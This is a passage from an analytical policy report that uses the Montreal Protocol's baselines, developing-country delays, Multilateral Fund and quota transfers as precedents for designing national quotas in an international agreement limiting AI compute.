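The parties knew of ways to limit how much a developing country could raise its quota by increasing consumption before its base year. For CFCs, the baseline is the country's average consumption in 1995–97 or 0.3 kilograms per person, whichever is lower, so consumption above 0.3 kilograms per person brought no extra quota. For HCFCs, the parties instead moved the base year in 2007 from 2015 to 2009–10, which removed about five years of possible growth. Neither the HCFC nor the HFC baseline has a per-person limit.

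The clearest account of companies preparing for a base period comes from China. CCR, a Chinese chemical-industry journal, reported that producers there added annual capacity for 80,000 tonnes of HFC-32, 60,000 of HFC-125 and 30,000 of HFC-134a in 2019. Some had hurried construction to finish their plants before 2020 and compete for larger quotas afterwards. They had the example of HCFCs, for which China had issued production quotas since 2013. When a quota makes a refrigerant scarce, its price rises sharply, so a company with a large quota earns more on every tonne.

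At full output, the new plants could make HFCs equivalent to about 307 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, based on the treaty's warming potentials. HFC-125 accounts for more than two-thirds of this, because a tonne of it counts as 3,500 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

China's ceiling on HFC consumption turned out to be loose. In *China's emissions of climate-harming refrigerants now more than a fifth*, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, gives the country's 2023 consumption as 769.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, or 85 per cent of its baseline. That puts the baseline at about 905 million tonnes, so China could increase its consumption by nearly 18 per cent without exceeding the limit. Even after the first cut, of 10 per cent in 2029, it could consume 45 million tonnes a year more than it did in 2023, until the next cut in 2035. Clare Perry, the group's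 climate campaign lead, said that the baseline calculation "provides too much room for growth".

Some of that room comes from the baseline formula rather than the building boom. A developing country's HFC baseline is its average consumption in 2020–22 plus 65 per cent of its HCFC baseline. Suppose a country averaged 100 million tonnes of HFCs in those years and has an HCFC baseline of 80 million tonnes in the same unit. Its HFC ceiling is 100 + 52 = 152, about half more than it was using, even if no company built anything to win quota. The 65 per cent matches the share of the HCFC baseline that developing countries could still use from 2020, so the formula in effect allows for HFCs to replace all of it. That HCFC allowance halved in 2025 and ends in 2030, apart from some servicing and special uses, but the addition to the HFC baseline remains.

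Exports also make it harder to tell how much the new plants raised China's baseline. HFCs that the plants sold abroad raised the country's production baseline but not its consumption baseline, and EIA's figures cover only consumption. The motive to inflate the baseline is well documented, but the size of its effect is uncertain and could be small compared with the effect of the formula.

### When the quantity doubles every year

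Baseline inflation was a minor problem for the ozone treaty, but it could decide the outcome for compute budgets because compute grows so much faster. If a quantity is multiplied by *r* each year, its average over the next three years is (*r* + *r*² + *r*³)/3 times today's level. At 4 per cent growth a year, the average is about 8 per cent above today's level. If the quantity doubles every year, the average is (2 + 4 + 8)/3, or about 4.7 times today's level.

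Actual growth is faster than that. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The table shows how this growth affects a baseline set over the next three years, and one set after a wait as long as the one for HFCs, for which the parties agreed in 2016 to use 2020–22 as the base years.

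| Yearly growth | Baseline if the base years are the next three | Baseline if they are four to six years away |
|---|---|---|
| 4 per cent | 1.08 times today's level | 1.22 times |
| Doubling | 4.7 times | 37 times |
| 2.5-fold | 8.1 times | 127 times |

These figures assume that no country builds more compute to win a larger quota. A country that does so gains a great deal. If two countries start with equal compute, and one doubles it each year while the other increases it 2.5-fold, the faster-growing country ends the three base years with 64 per cent of their combined baseline and keeps that share for as long as the agreement lasts.

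A past base year has the opposite fault, because it can require deep cuts when capacity is growing quickly. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The CFC freeze took effect about three years after its 1986 base year. At 3.3-fold a year, capacity multiplies by 36 in three years, so a freeze at the base-year level would require owners to switch off 97 per cent of it. If capacity grew 4 per cent a year, the same freeze would require a cut of 11 per cent.

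The 1986 baseline fixed each country's share and, added up over all countries, the world total. With compute, negotiators would probably have to set the two separately. They could base each country's share on a past year, which nobody can inflate any longer, and bargain over the world total. This is an inference from the arithmetic, not a published proposal.

Plan A's limit of fourfold growth a year avoids fixed base years, but it may bring back the old incentive in another form. If each country's allowance is four times what it produced the year before, a country that builds only half its allowance this year will get only half the allowance it could have had next year. Its government would then have a reason to build the full amount even if nobody needed the chips.

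Countries should find a baseline easier to agree on if growth in compute slows. Europe 2031, which measures compute by the power that data centres draw, puts yearly growth at around 2.2-fold now and projects a fall to 1.25-fold by 2031. At that rate, a baseline averaged over the following three years would be only 59 per cent above the starting level. However, waiting until then would mean several more years without a limit.

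### National shares of compute

Any agreement based on past shares would start from a lopsided distribution. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72 per cent of the AI compute delivered since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share is rising and reached 78 per cent of newly acquired compute in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the same data.

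Suppose the world has 100 units of compute today, of which the United States has 72 and China 10. If every country's compute doubles each year, a baseline averaged over the next three years would give the United States 336 units and China 47. The ratio between them would stay the same, but the gap would widen from 62 units to 289.

The choice of unit matters nearly as much as the choice of year. China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number, according to the Taiwanese report. Europe 2031 puts China's share of the world's AI compute at about 11 per cent by electrical power but only about 5 per cent in H100-equivalents, because Chinese chips do less work per watt. Chinese negotiators would therefore do best to ask for a count of chips, and American negotiators for H100-equivalents. Even estimates meant to reflect what the chips can do differ by a factor of two, since Epoch AI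 puts China's share at 10 per cent. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, November 2025) puts China at 15 per cent, the United States at 75 and the European Union at 5.

Smuggling makes China's figure even more uncertain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of all the compute there, but the number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. A baseline that counted only chips China had bought legally or made at home would leave out that third. If the baseline counted every chip, Beijing would have to declare the smuggled ones and would gain a permanent quota for them. The Montreal Protocol's 1986 baseline didn't have a comparable problem, because trade in CFCs was legal then and there was no quota to evade.

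The agreement could also assign chips to their owner's country. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and some of it is in other countries. Under this rule, those five companies alone would give the United States nearly the share it now has by location.

Past use is only one possible basis for sharing. The first column of the table below combines Epoch AI's shares for the United States and China with the European share from Abecassis and colleagues. Another column divides the same total by population, and the last divides it equally among the states that have joined the ozone treaty.

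| Percentage of the world total | Past share | By population | Equal for every state |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72 | 4 | 0.5 |
| China | 10 | 17 | 0.5 |
| European Union, all members together | 5 | 5 | 14 |
| Everyone else | 13 | 74 | 85 |

Under a population rule, the United States would lose about 94 per cent of its share, while China's would grow by 70 per cent. India would gain most, because it has about 18 per cent of the world's people and under a historical rule would have to split 13 per cent with more than 160 other countries. The European Union's share would be almost the same under both rules. If every state got the same amount, small countries would gain, but most of them have no large data centres and could do little with a quota except sell it. The United States would lose so much under either a population rule or equal shares that it is hard to imagine an American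 government signing, and a limit on compute would achieve little without it.

The United States and China might instead agree to pool their combined 82 per cent share and split it equally, leaving each with 41 per cent. China would quadruple its share and the United States would give up more than two-fifths of its own. This is roughly the enforced tie that Plan A aims for and that Salib thinks China would insist on. A historical baseline would hold China at about a seventh of the American level.

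The ozone treaty's historical shares were easier to accept because they were temporary. Once every developed country's CFC ceiling had reached zero, it no longer mattered who had started with the most. The exception is HFCs, for which developed countries' ceilings stop at 15 per cent of the baseline, so a country that used more in 2011–13 keeps a larger quota indefinitely. A compute budget would resemble the HFC limits in this respect, since nobody proposes to reduce the world's compute to zero, and countries could be expected to fight much harder over lasting shares.

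Developing countries did better with future base years under the ozone treaty because their use was growing faster than rich countries' use, so waiting raised their share. With compute, the leading country has been widening its lead. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main AI chip maker, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. If that is right, China would do better with an early base year. But Europe 2031 forecasts that China's share of compute, measured by electrical power, will rise from 11 to about 15 per cent by 2031, which would favour a late one.

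### The quotas that Washington wrote

The only national quotas for AI chips so far are ones the United States drew up for other countries. They limited what those countries could buy but not American compute, so they are poor models for a treaty. They do show what happens when someone has to set a numerical limit for a country.

According to *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the US Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion of January 2025 sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy AI chips freely, while China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo could expect a refusal. Most countries fell in between, and each of these had the same cap of 49,901 H100-equivalents in total through 2027. A country that used up its cap in 2025 would have had to wait until after 2027 for more. Purchases of up to 1,699 H100-equivalents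 did not count toward the cap, and companies that met strict security conditions could apply for a separate allowance that rose to about 320,000 by the end of 2027.

This cap had no baseline and gave India, Switzerland and Yemen the same 49,901 H100s each, so its effects were very uneven. India could have about 34 H100s for every million people and Switzerland about 5,500. CSIS expected Malaysia to be the hardest hit, because its data centres were on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts in 2027. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip with cooling, 49,901 H100s need only about 70 megawatts. A cap based on past use would hardly have helped Malaysia either, since nearly all of that growth was still to come. The cap did not constrain countries with no such plans, and some in the Middle East and Central Asia stood to gain, because until then they had needed a licence for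 any purchase.

CSIS also points out that a cap fixed in H100-equivalents covers fewer chips as the chips improve. A cap of 50,000 H100s allows only about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200s or 13,000 of its GB300s. The total computing power allowed stays the same, but a capped country falls behind countries without a cap. If the world adds 2.5 times as much computing power each year as the year before, a fixed allowance will be about a sixteenth as large relative to those additions after three years. According to CSIS, this was close to the purpose, which was to keep the middle tier at least a generation behind the frontier. CSIS warned that countries held back in this way might build a separate supply of AI technology or turn to Chinese open-source models.

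Another limit in the same rule would have risen with a company's total compute. American companies with a general authorisation could place no more than 7 per cent of their AI computing power in any one middle-tier country. A company that doubled its compute could have doubled the amount it placed in Malaysia, but Malaysia's own cap would have stayed at 49,901.

These caps never bound anyone, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) abandoned the rule before 15 May 2025, when exporters would have had to start complying, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

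The quota for China came a year later and is set differently, as a share of American purchases. Until January 2026, BIS by default refused licences to sell advanced AI chips to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced this with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200, its equivalents and weaker chips, provided they were already on sale in the United States. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from CNAS, another Washington think tank, explains that the policy also caps total shipments of each type of chip to China at 50 per cent of what American buyers have bought.

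China's ceiling thus depends on another country's past purchases. CNAS estimates that Nvidia had sold two million H200s, about 85 per cent of them to American customers, which would let China buy up to 850,000. Including AMD's MI325X brings the total to about 890,000 H200-equivalents, more than twice what CNAS expects Chinese factories to make in 2026. If Washington also licensed the other chips the rule allows, the total could reach 2.3 million. The Diffusion Framework would have shut China out. Counting each H200 as one H100-equivalent, the 890,000 that China could now buy is roughly 18 times what that framework would have allowed India over three years.

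A baseline tied to one chip model becomes outdated once the leading buyers stop wanting that model. China's ceiling for the H200 is 50 per cent of the American total for that chip. American buyers have moved on to newer chips, which the rule does not cover, so their H200 total has almost stopped rising, and so has China's ceiling. The cap therefore does not ensure that China keeps up at half the American pace. CNAS reckons that the American lead will widen if American compute keeps tripling each year while the exports stay fixed.

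A ceiling also does not oblige anyone to buy chips. According to CNAS, Chinese customs officials reportedly told agents in January 2026 that H200s could not enter the country, and the government told technology companies not to buy them "unless necessary". CNAS suggests that one possible motive was to keep up demand for chips from Huawei and other Chinese makers. If a baseline counted only installed chips, that policy would also have reduced China's quota.

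As of early December 2026, almost all of the Diffusion Framework has been formally rescinded, most of it by the November rule on remote access to chips, according to Morrison Foerster. The firm lists two surviving parts: a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of American controls over chips made abroad with American technology. It does not list the country caps. The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but excludes many American-owned buyers. The rule is open for public comment until 19 January 2027.

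The 50 per cent cap on sales to China seems to still stand, since Morrison Foerster does not list it among the November rule's changes. CNAS describes the cap as a statement of current policy more than a hard limit, because the administration can approve exports above it or rewrite the rule at any time.

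## Later deadlines and funding for developing countries

Quotas based on past use favour countries that industrialised early. To bring in developing countries, the Montreal Protocol's negotiators gave them ten more years to meet the deadlines and, in 1990, added a fund to pay for their compliance.

### Who qualified, and for what

Under the original Article 5, published by UNEP, a developing country qualified for later deadlines if it consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled substances per person a year when the treaty took effect for it, or at any time in the following ten years. The parties later replaced the ten-year period with a fixed cut-off date of 1 January 1999. The article sets no income limit and has no rule for removing countries as they grow richer. Countries that qualify are known as "Article 5 parties", and China is still one of them.

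During the delay, a country's consumption had to stay below the same 0.3 kilograms per person. This limit was loose, because developing countries had roughly four billion people in the late 1980s and could together have consumed about 1.2 million ODP-tonnes a year without breaking it. World production of ozone-depleting chemicals was then about 1.8 million tonnes, so growth in developing countries could have undone much of what other countries cut.

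For CFCs, the delay grew from ten years to fourteen. The current text of Article 5, also published by UNEP, adds the ten years to the schedule the parties adopted in London in June 1990, under which developed countries would phase out CFCs by 2000. In 1992 developed countries moved their deadline to 1996, but developing countries kept theirs at 2010. The ceiling for developing countries was 100 per cent of the baseline from mid-1999, 50 per cent from 2005, 15 per cent from 2007 and zero from 2010.

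Many developing countries had no CFC factory. If every plant in the developed world had closed in 1996, they would have had to buy from the few remaining producers, such as China and India, or build their own plants. The treaty therefore let developed countries exceed their production ceilings, but only to meet developing countries' "basic domestic needs", which Article 5 does not define. A developing country that still could not get enough could notify the Secretariat, and the parties would decide what to do at their next meeting.

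At first, the extra allowance to produce for developing countries was a flat percentage of past production, which for halons was 15 per cent of a country's 1986 output. UNEP's *The Report of the Legal Drafting Group on Possible Adjustments and Amendment* (1999) contains draft rules that would instead base the halon allowance, like the one for CFCs, on actual output for developing countries in 1995–97, and end it in 2010. For example, a country that made 20,000 ODP-tonnes of halons in 1986 could make 3,000 a year for developing countries under the flat percentage. If it made only 1,000 a year for them in 1995–97, the draft rules would cut its allowance to 1,000, so it could not expand those sales before the allowance ended.

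### Two timetables for HFCs

When the parties added HFCs in Kigali in 2016, they agreed on two timetables for developing countries.

| Ceiling, as a percentage of the baseline | Most developing countries, including China | India, the Gulf states and some others |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2024–28 | 2028–31 |
| 90 | 2029–34 | 2032–36 |
| 80 | No such step | 2037–41 |
| 70 | 2035–39 | 2042–46 |
| 50 | 2040–44 | No such step |
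| Final level | 20 from 2045 | 15 from 2047 |

Both groups reach their final level about ten years after developed countries do. India's consumption limit falls slowly for a long time and then drops sharply, from 70 per cent of its baseline in 2046 to 15 per cent in 2047.

Almost all parties have met their initial targets, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), and HFC production and consumption in developing countries started to fall in 2023. This was a year before the freeze, but also the first year after most of these countries' base period, and buying more HFCs that year no longer raised any country's quota.

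### How China and India got a fund

In the 1987 text, the parties agreed to help developing countries obtain substitutes and to facilitate aid, credits and subsidies. They did not specify an amount or create a fund, and China did not join.

*The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Zhao and Ortolano, 2003), which draws on interviews with officials, describes the argument within the Chinese government over joining the Montreal Protocol. The State Planning Commission thought the country lacked the money and technology to replace the controlled chemicals. The Ministry of Chemical Industry worried about factories, most of which had only just opened. The Ministry of Light Industry, which supervised refrigerator makers, wanted to join because otherwise China could not export refrigerators made with CFCs to the treaty's members. The ministries eventually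 agreed that China would not sign until the treaty guaranteed financial and technical help.

China was in a strong position to ask for funding because it was the largest producer and consumer of these chemicals in the developing world and could have expanded quickly. It proposed an international fund at the parties' first meeting, in Helsinki in 1989, and lobbied for it alongside India. They argued that developed countries had done most of the damage and should bear most of the cost. The parties created an interim fund in London the next year, and China ratified the London amendment in June 1991.

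### Who pays, and for what

Article 10 of the Protocol requires developed countries to finance the Multilateral Fund. They divide the bill according to the scale used for United Nations dues. The fund pays developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", which are the extra costs of complying with the Protocol. If a new refrigerator factory would cost $5 million using CFCs and $6 million using a substitute, the fund pays the $1 million difference and the owner pays the other $5 million. This keeps the fund small relative to the industries it changes. Since 1991 it has approved more than $4 billion in funding.

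The committee that approves the spending has seven seats for developed countries and seven for developing countries. China and the United States both held seats in 2025, according to UNEP.

To get money from the fund, a government has to submit a national plan, set up an office to run it and report its progress every year. China first applied project by project. In 1998 it began applying with a single plan for a whole industry, starting with halons, and received each year's instalment only if it had met that year's target. Zhao and Ortolano report that under this arrangement the fund could see halon production fall and the Chinese government could control who got the money.

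Governments negotiate the fund's budget every three years. For 2021–23 they agreed on $540 million, of which $475 million was new money, according to IISD's *Montreal Protocol concludes Multilateral Fund replenishment talks*. The 2024–26 budget was the largest ever, at just under $1 billion, according to IISD's *Ozone cultivates synergies to tackle environmental challenges*.

The latest funding round ended in Kigali on 7 November 2026, when the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027–29. Of this, $360 million is new and $335 million is unspent money from earlier years. The parties' own expert panel had put the need at between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), so the agreed sum is 57 per cent of the lowest estimate. The Ozone Secretariat calls the support "adequate", but many delegates said it did not reflect what developing countries will need, according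 to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). Slow spending appears to be part of the problem, given the size of the carry-over, but new contributions are also 24 per cent lower than in 2021–23.

### If the money does not come

Developing countries also obtained a legal link between the money and their duties. It takes up three paragraphs of Article 5:

- Paragraph 5 states that developing countries' capacity to comply "will depend upon the effective implementation" of the promised finance and technology transfer.
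- Paragraph 6 lets a developing country notify the Secretariat that it has taken "all practicable steps" and still cannot comply because the help was inadequate. The parties must then decide at their next meeting what to do.
- Paragraph 7 bars the parties from starting the treaty's procedure for breaches against that country until the meeting, or for longer if they so decide.

A government therefore can't just ignore its ceiling when a grant is late. The parties decide on its complaint by consensus if they can. Otherwise, the decision needs a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the developed ones, so donors can't dismiss the complaint on their own.

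In 1996 China's government said it would meet the treaty's requirements provided that "sufficient funds are made available" and the technology was provided. It had reason to worry about funding, because late contributions had left the fund nearly $10 million short for eligible projects in December 1994. Some experts suspected that donors had slowed their payments once developing countries had ratified. According to Zhao and Ortolano, Chinese officials pushed for a phase-out well ahead of the deadlines, partly because they feared the funding would run out.

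### What happened during the delay

By 1997 China accounted for 34 per cent of the world's production of ozone-depleting substances and 30 per cent of consumption. Its share had risen partly because its own production and use grew. China's economy grew by about 12 per cent a year in the first half of the 1990s, and refrigerators, foam and fire protection were among its fastest-growing industries. It imported 40 per cent of the CFCs it used in 1991, but only 5 per cent by 1997. It also sold more CFCs and halons abroad, mainly in South-East Asia. The rest of the rise came from the closure of factories in other countries.

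China missed the voluntary targets it had set for 1996. It then changed its methods and met the CFC freeze in 1999. In July 2007, two and a half years before the deadline, it stopped making CFCs except for a few exempted uses, but some factories later made CFC-11 illegally.

Zhao and Ortolano consider the fund the main reason why China joined and complied. They also credit China's wish to look like a responsible power and its environment agency's interest in gaining authority. Interviews are better evidence of officials' motives than of what China would have done without the money, but China's refusal to sign before 1990 also supports their view of the fund.

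### Credits for destroying HFC-23

The Clean Development Mechanism, a carbon credit scheme under the Kyoto Protocol climate treaty, paid Chinese factories in a way that made them pollute more. It was separate from the Multilateral Fund. From 2006, the factories could earn credits for burning their HFC-23, a by-product of making HCFC-22, which is used as a refrigerant and to make Teflon. Developed countries bought the credits to meet their own climate targets.

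Producers then made more HCFC-22 than they needed and ran their plants as inefficiently as possible so that they would have more HFC-23 to destroy, according to Inside Climate News' *China Just Entered a Major International Climate Agreement*. A campaigner at the Environmental Investigation Agency said generating the gas became "their main business".

Destroying a tonne of HFC-23 costs about $2,900 at a plant that already has an incinerator, according to a later estimate for the United Nations. A tonne of the gas warms the climate as much as 14,600 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so even if a credit for one tonne of carbon dioxide had sold for a dollar, the factory would have earned about five times the cost of destroying the gas.

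The European Union, the largest buyer, stopped paying in 2013, and the price of credits collapsed. HFC-23 emissions soon exceeded their level before the scheme and are still higher than countries' reports can explain.

China tried again in 2015 with a national subsidy. It paid less per tonne, and only to existing plants, so nobody could profit by building a new one. According to United Nations documents based on reports that the World Bank verified, the subsidy eliminated 98 per cent of emissions at 11 producers. New plants had to destroy their HFC-23 without payment, but a professor at Peking University told Inside Climate News that nobody really verified their reports. The subsidy ended in 2019.

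A compute agreement could repeat the Clean Development Mechanism's mistake if it paid countries for every chip they switched off. The price of a given amount of computing power falls by about 30 per cent a year, according to Astral Codex Ten. If the agreement paid half of today's price for each H100-equivalent retired, then after two years the same computing power would cost only 49 per cent of today's price, and companies could profit by buying new chips and retiring them. A safer design, closer to China's subsidy, would pay only for chips installed before the agreement.

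### A later deadline for compute

The ten-year delay was tolerable for CFCs partly because their use grew slowly compared with compute. If a country's CFC use had grown as fast as the Chinese economy did in the early 1990s, it would have roughly tripled in ten years. If a country's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, it increases more than 9,500-fold in ten years.

China is the main difficulty. It is an Article 5 party, but it has more AI compute than any country except the United States. It would easily qualify for later deadlines under a per-person test like the Protocol's 0.3 kilograms. With about 17 per cent of the world's people and 10 per cent of its compute, China has about 0.6 times the world average per person, while the United States has 18 times. If the United States froze its compute at 72 per cent of today's world total, and China's doubled every year under a later deadline, China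 would overtake the American level within three years. China might not grow that fast while export controls last and Huawei makes so few chips, but no American government is likely to sign an agreement that depends on those constraints lasting.

Negotiators could instead limit the later deadlines to countries with a small share of the world total, for example less than 1 per cent. This would exclude China and admit nearly every developing country. China might object to losing the developing-country status it has held in the ozone treaty since 1991, though later deadlines would matter less to China if the agreement gave it parity with the United States.

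The case for giving countries with little compute some delay is that they have contributed little to the danger and need time to set up inspections and train officials. The ozone treaty's delay also made compliance cheaper, because companies in developed countries had developed the substitutes by the time developing countries needed them.

That last benefit would probably not carry over, because compute has no obvious substitute. Delay may also become more dangerous each year, whereas a tonne of CFC-12 emitted late does no more damage than one emitted early. According to Astral Codex Ten, the price of running AI falls by 98 per cent a year per token (a small piece of text that a model reads or writes). Chips get only 30 per cent cheaper a year, so most of that fall must come from more efficient models and software. If training improves in a similar way, a country that is still exempt in ten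 years could build a dangerous model with an amount of compute that looks harmless today.

The ceiling that applied during the delay seems more useful for compute than the delay itself. Countries could remain exempt for as long as they stay below it, with no end date. The ceiling would have to be very low, because if each of about 165 countries could hold up to 0.25 per cent of today's world total, together they could reach 41 per cent, three times what they have now. The agreement would also have to count chips that Chinese or American companies rent in exempt countries, or other countries' computing would move there.

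### A share of compute as a reason to join

Plan A would offer other countries a share of compute instead of extra time. According to Astral Codex Ten, AI companies would also have to publish their research methods, so any country with enough chips could train a comparable model. The planners predict that by 2035 about ten AI companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter as much compute as the leading one.

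If the aim is to limit the world's total, giving developing countries a share of it has a major advantage over giving them a delay. Suppose the total is 100 units. If developing countries get a delay, whatever they build comes on top of the 100. If they get a share of 10, the other countries are left with 90. But the United States and China would have to give up those 10 units.

Many governments would want such a share. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency preserving choice between the United States and China* warns that Europe, Japan and other middle powers are at high risk of becoming permanently dependent on the two leading countries. Abecassis and colleagues see the same danger but think these countries could pool their compute, talent and data to develop competitive models themselves. If they can, the share on offer would have to be worth more than what they could build together.

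Governments can also withhold access to chips. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a non-proliferation regime for advanced chips that would build on today's export controls. The Multilateral Fund had similar leverage, because countries that neglected their reports lost their grants.

One argument against shares is their cost. Astral Codex Ten gives the price of an H100 as $40,000. At that price, the fund's whole budget for 2027–29 would buy about 17,000 H100s, and giving 10,000 to each of 150 countries would cost $60 billion, not counting buildings or electricity. Countries could buy their own chips, but then a share would only be permission to buy, which is worth little to a poor country.

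A country with a share might also depend on the United States and China to keep using it. Under Plan A, software on the chips would eventually let either of them halt the chips' work at any time. If that applied to other countries' shares as well, a government could lose its compute over a dispute it had no part in. By contrast, donors to the Multilateral Fund cannot switch off a factory that the Fund helped to convert.

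The plan also lacks a procedure for settling such disputes. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan leaves decisions about permitted uses of compute to bargaining between governments, in which the strongest would have the most influence. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that the planners had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better design, and thought even a loose arrangement would be significantly better than none. This is a weak answer for a small country, which would have little influence in that bargaining and less protection than the Multilateral Fund's equal seats gave.

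In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman doubts that other countries would join as easily as Plan A assumes. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the European Union all have leverage, and he expects them to bargain over technology, exemptions and security guarantees. The history of the Multilateral Fund supports him. China and India could hold out until they got the fund because they were able to make more CFCs themselves. The few countries that can make advanced chips, or the machines that produce them, could demand large shares. Most developing countries have no comparable threat and might have to accept what the others offer.

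Countries that did get shares would probably want their own version of Article 5(6), so that they could seek relief from their ceilings if the promised chips were not delivered. Under the ozone treaty, the parties do not consider such a complaint until their next meeting, which can be most of a year away. Because compute is growing 2.5-fold a year, the parties to a compute agreement would need to decide within weeks.

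## Transfers of production rights between countries

As the Montreal Protocol's production limits fell, chemical companies could use less of their plants' capacity, and two plants running at half capacity cost more than one running at full capacity. The treaty therefore allows a country to transfer part of its production quota to another country, so that one plant can close while the other makes more. The treaty's term for these transfers is "industrial rationalization", and their stated purposes are "achieving economic efficiencies" and making up for shortages when plants close.

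### From small producers to everyone

The 1987 text gave the full right to transfer production only to small producers, countries that had made less than 25,000 ODP-tonnes of CFCs in 1986. Larger producers could use transfers to raise their output by no more than 10 to 15 per cent of its 1986 level, according to *Lessons from Existing Trading Systems for International Greenhouse Gas Emission Trading* (Mullins, 1997), a study for the OECD. The parties dropped the restriction in London in 1990.

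The current Article 2(5), as published by UNEP, allows any country to transfer any part of its production limit to any other for one or more of the treaty's yearly periods. The only condition on quantity is that the two countries' combined production of each group of chemicals stays within their combined limits. If their limits are 40 and 60 and the first country transfers 15, their limits become 25 and 75. Both countries must tell the Secretariat the terms and period by the time of the transfer, but they don't need the other parties' approval.

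A transfer of production doesn't change either country's consumption limit. Exports don't count as consumption, so the buyer, which can now make 75, has to export the extra 15 unless it has room to spare under its consumption limit.

Apart from the joint ceilings open to European Union members, the treaty lets countries transfer consumption rights only for HCFCs. Article 2(5 bis) limits these transfers to developed countries, and the seller must have consumed no more than 0.25 ODP-weighted kilograms of CFCs per person in 1989. The United States used roughly a kilogram per person in the late 1980s, judging by its one-third share of world use and the output figures in Nangle (1989), in *Stratospheric Ozone*. It could therefore buy HCFC rights under this article but not sell them.

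### How American companies traded

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) divided the American quota into allowances for five CFC producers, three halon producers and the companies that imported the chemicals, based on their market shares in 1986. Companies could sell their allowances to one another. The EPA took up to three working days to check that the seller had enough left, and it cancelled 1 per cent of the amount in each trade, because the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990 required trading to bring the total down. The allowances were free but worth a lot of money, so the government taxed the chemicals to recover some of the gain.

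Selling abroad was harder. Under the United States Code's *Transfers among Parties to Montreal Protocol* (2013), a transfer to another country obliges the EPA to lower the national production limit to the smallest of three figures:

- the most the treaty allows, minus the amount transferred
- the most American law allows, minus the amount transferred
- the country's average actual production over the previous three years, minus the amount transferred

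Suppose the treaty allows 100 units, American law allows 90, factories have been making 70, and a company sells the right to make 20 abroad. Subtracting 20 from each gives 80, 70 and 50, and the lowest figure, 50, becomes the new limit. The third figure prevents a country from selling quota that it wasn't using. Without it, the limit would be 70, so American factories could carry on as before while the buyer made 20 more, and the world's output would rise by 20 without anyone breaking a limit.

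The company that sells abroad bears this loss. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Availability of production allowances in addition to baseline production allowances*, it gives up the amount it sells plus the unused part of the national quota. In the example, it would lose 40 units of allowance to sell 20, unless other companies also sold the same chemical abroad that year and shared the loss. The EPA can refuse a sale because of economic hardship, effects on trade or harm to the environment. An American company that buys from abroad needs a signed document from the embassy of the seller's country confirming that the seller's government has cut its own limit by the same three-figure rule.

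The table gives the trades that American companies made before the phase-out, from EPA data that Mullins reproduces.

| Year | International trades | Tonnes | Trades between American companies | Tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | – | – | 4 | 1,152 |
| 1990 | – | – | 15 | 1,017 |
| 1991 | – | – | 48 | 80,707 |
| 1992 | 1 | 541 | 171 | 73,355 |
| 1993 | 4 | 11,695 | 123 | 67,264 |
| 1994 | 9 | 13,452 | 138 | 56,657 |
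| 1995 | 6 | 10,329 | 62 | 40,933 |
| Total | 20 | 36,016 | 561 | 321,085 |

Domestic trades moved about nine times as much tonnage as international ones. The international figures are uncertain because Mullins gives about 40 trades and 45,000 tonnes elsewhere for the same seven years. European companies traded between 20,000 and 40,000 tonnes in 1992 and 1993, much of it between member states.

Dow Chemical's transfer of production rights for methyl chloroform, a solvent, is a good example of what the rule was for. When the Canadian market shrank, Dow stopped making the solvent in Canada and moved 4,500 tonnes of production to the United States, because making more there and shipping it to Canada cost less than running two plants below capacity. Dow stopped its American production too at the end of 1993.

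The market stayed small partly because few companies could trade. According to Mullins, the world had only 17 producers when the treaty came into force. By 1996 there were 79, but 57 were outside the OECD, mainly in India and China, and governments tended to reject transfers involving developing countries that had no agreed limits yet. The trades were private contracts between large companies, which kept the details secret. Having few traders and little paperwork kept the cost of each deal low.

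By January 1994, governments had not notified the Secretariat of any transfers, although companies had been trading across borders since at least 1992. UNEP staff told Mullins that this mattered little because countries were within their national limits. Most of the international market closed in 1996. Since 1 January of that year, American companies have not been able to trade production or consumption allowances with other countries for the most damaging chemicals, except methyl bromide.

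### When the buyer gains power

It made no difference to the ozone layer whether Dow's solvent came from Canada or the United States. CFCs can last up to 120 years, according to Nangle, which is long enough for them to spread around the world from wherever they escape. The treaty could leave transfers to the two countries involved because nobody else was worse off.

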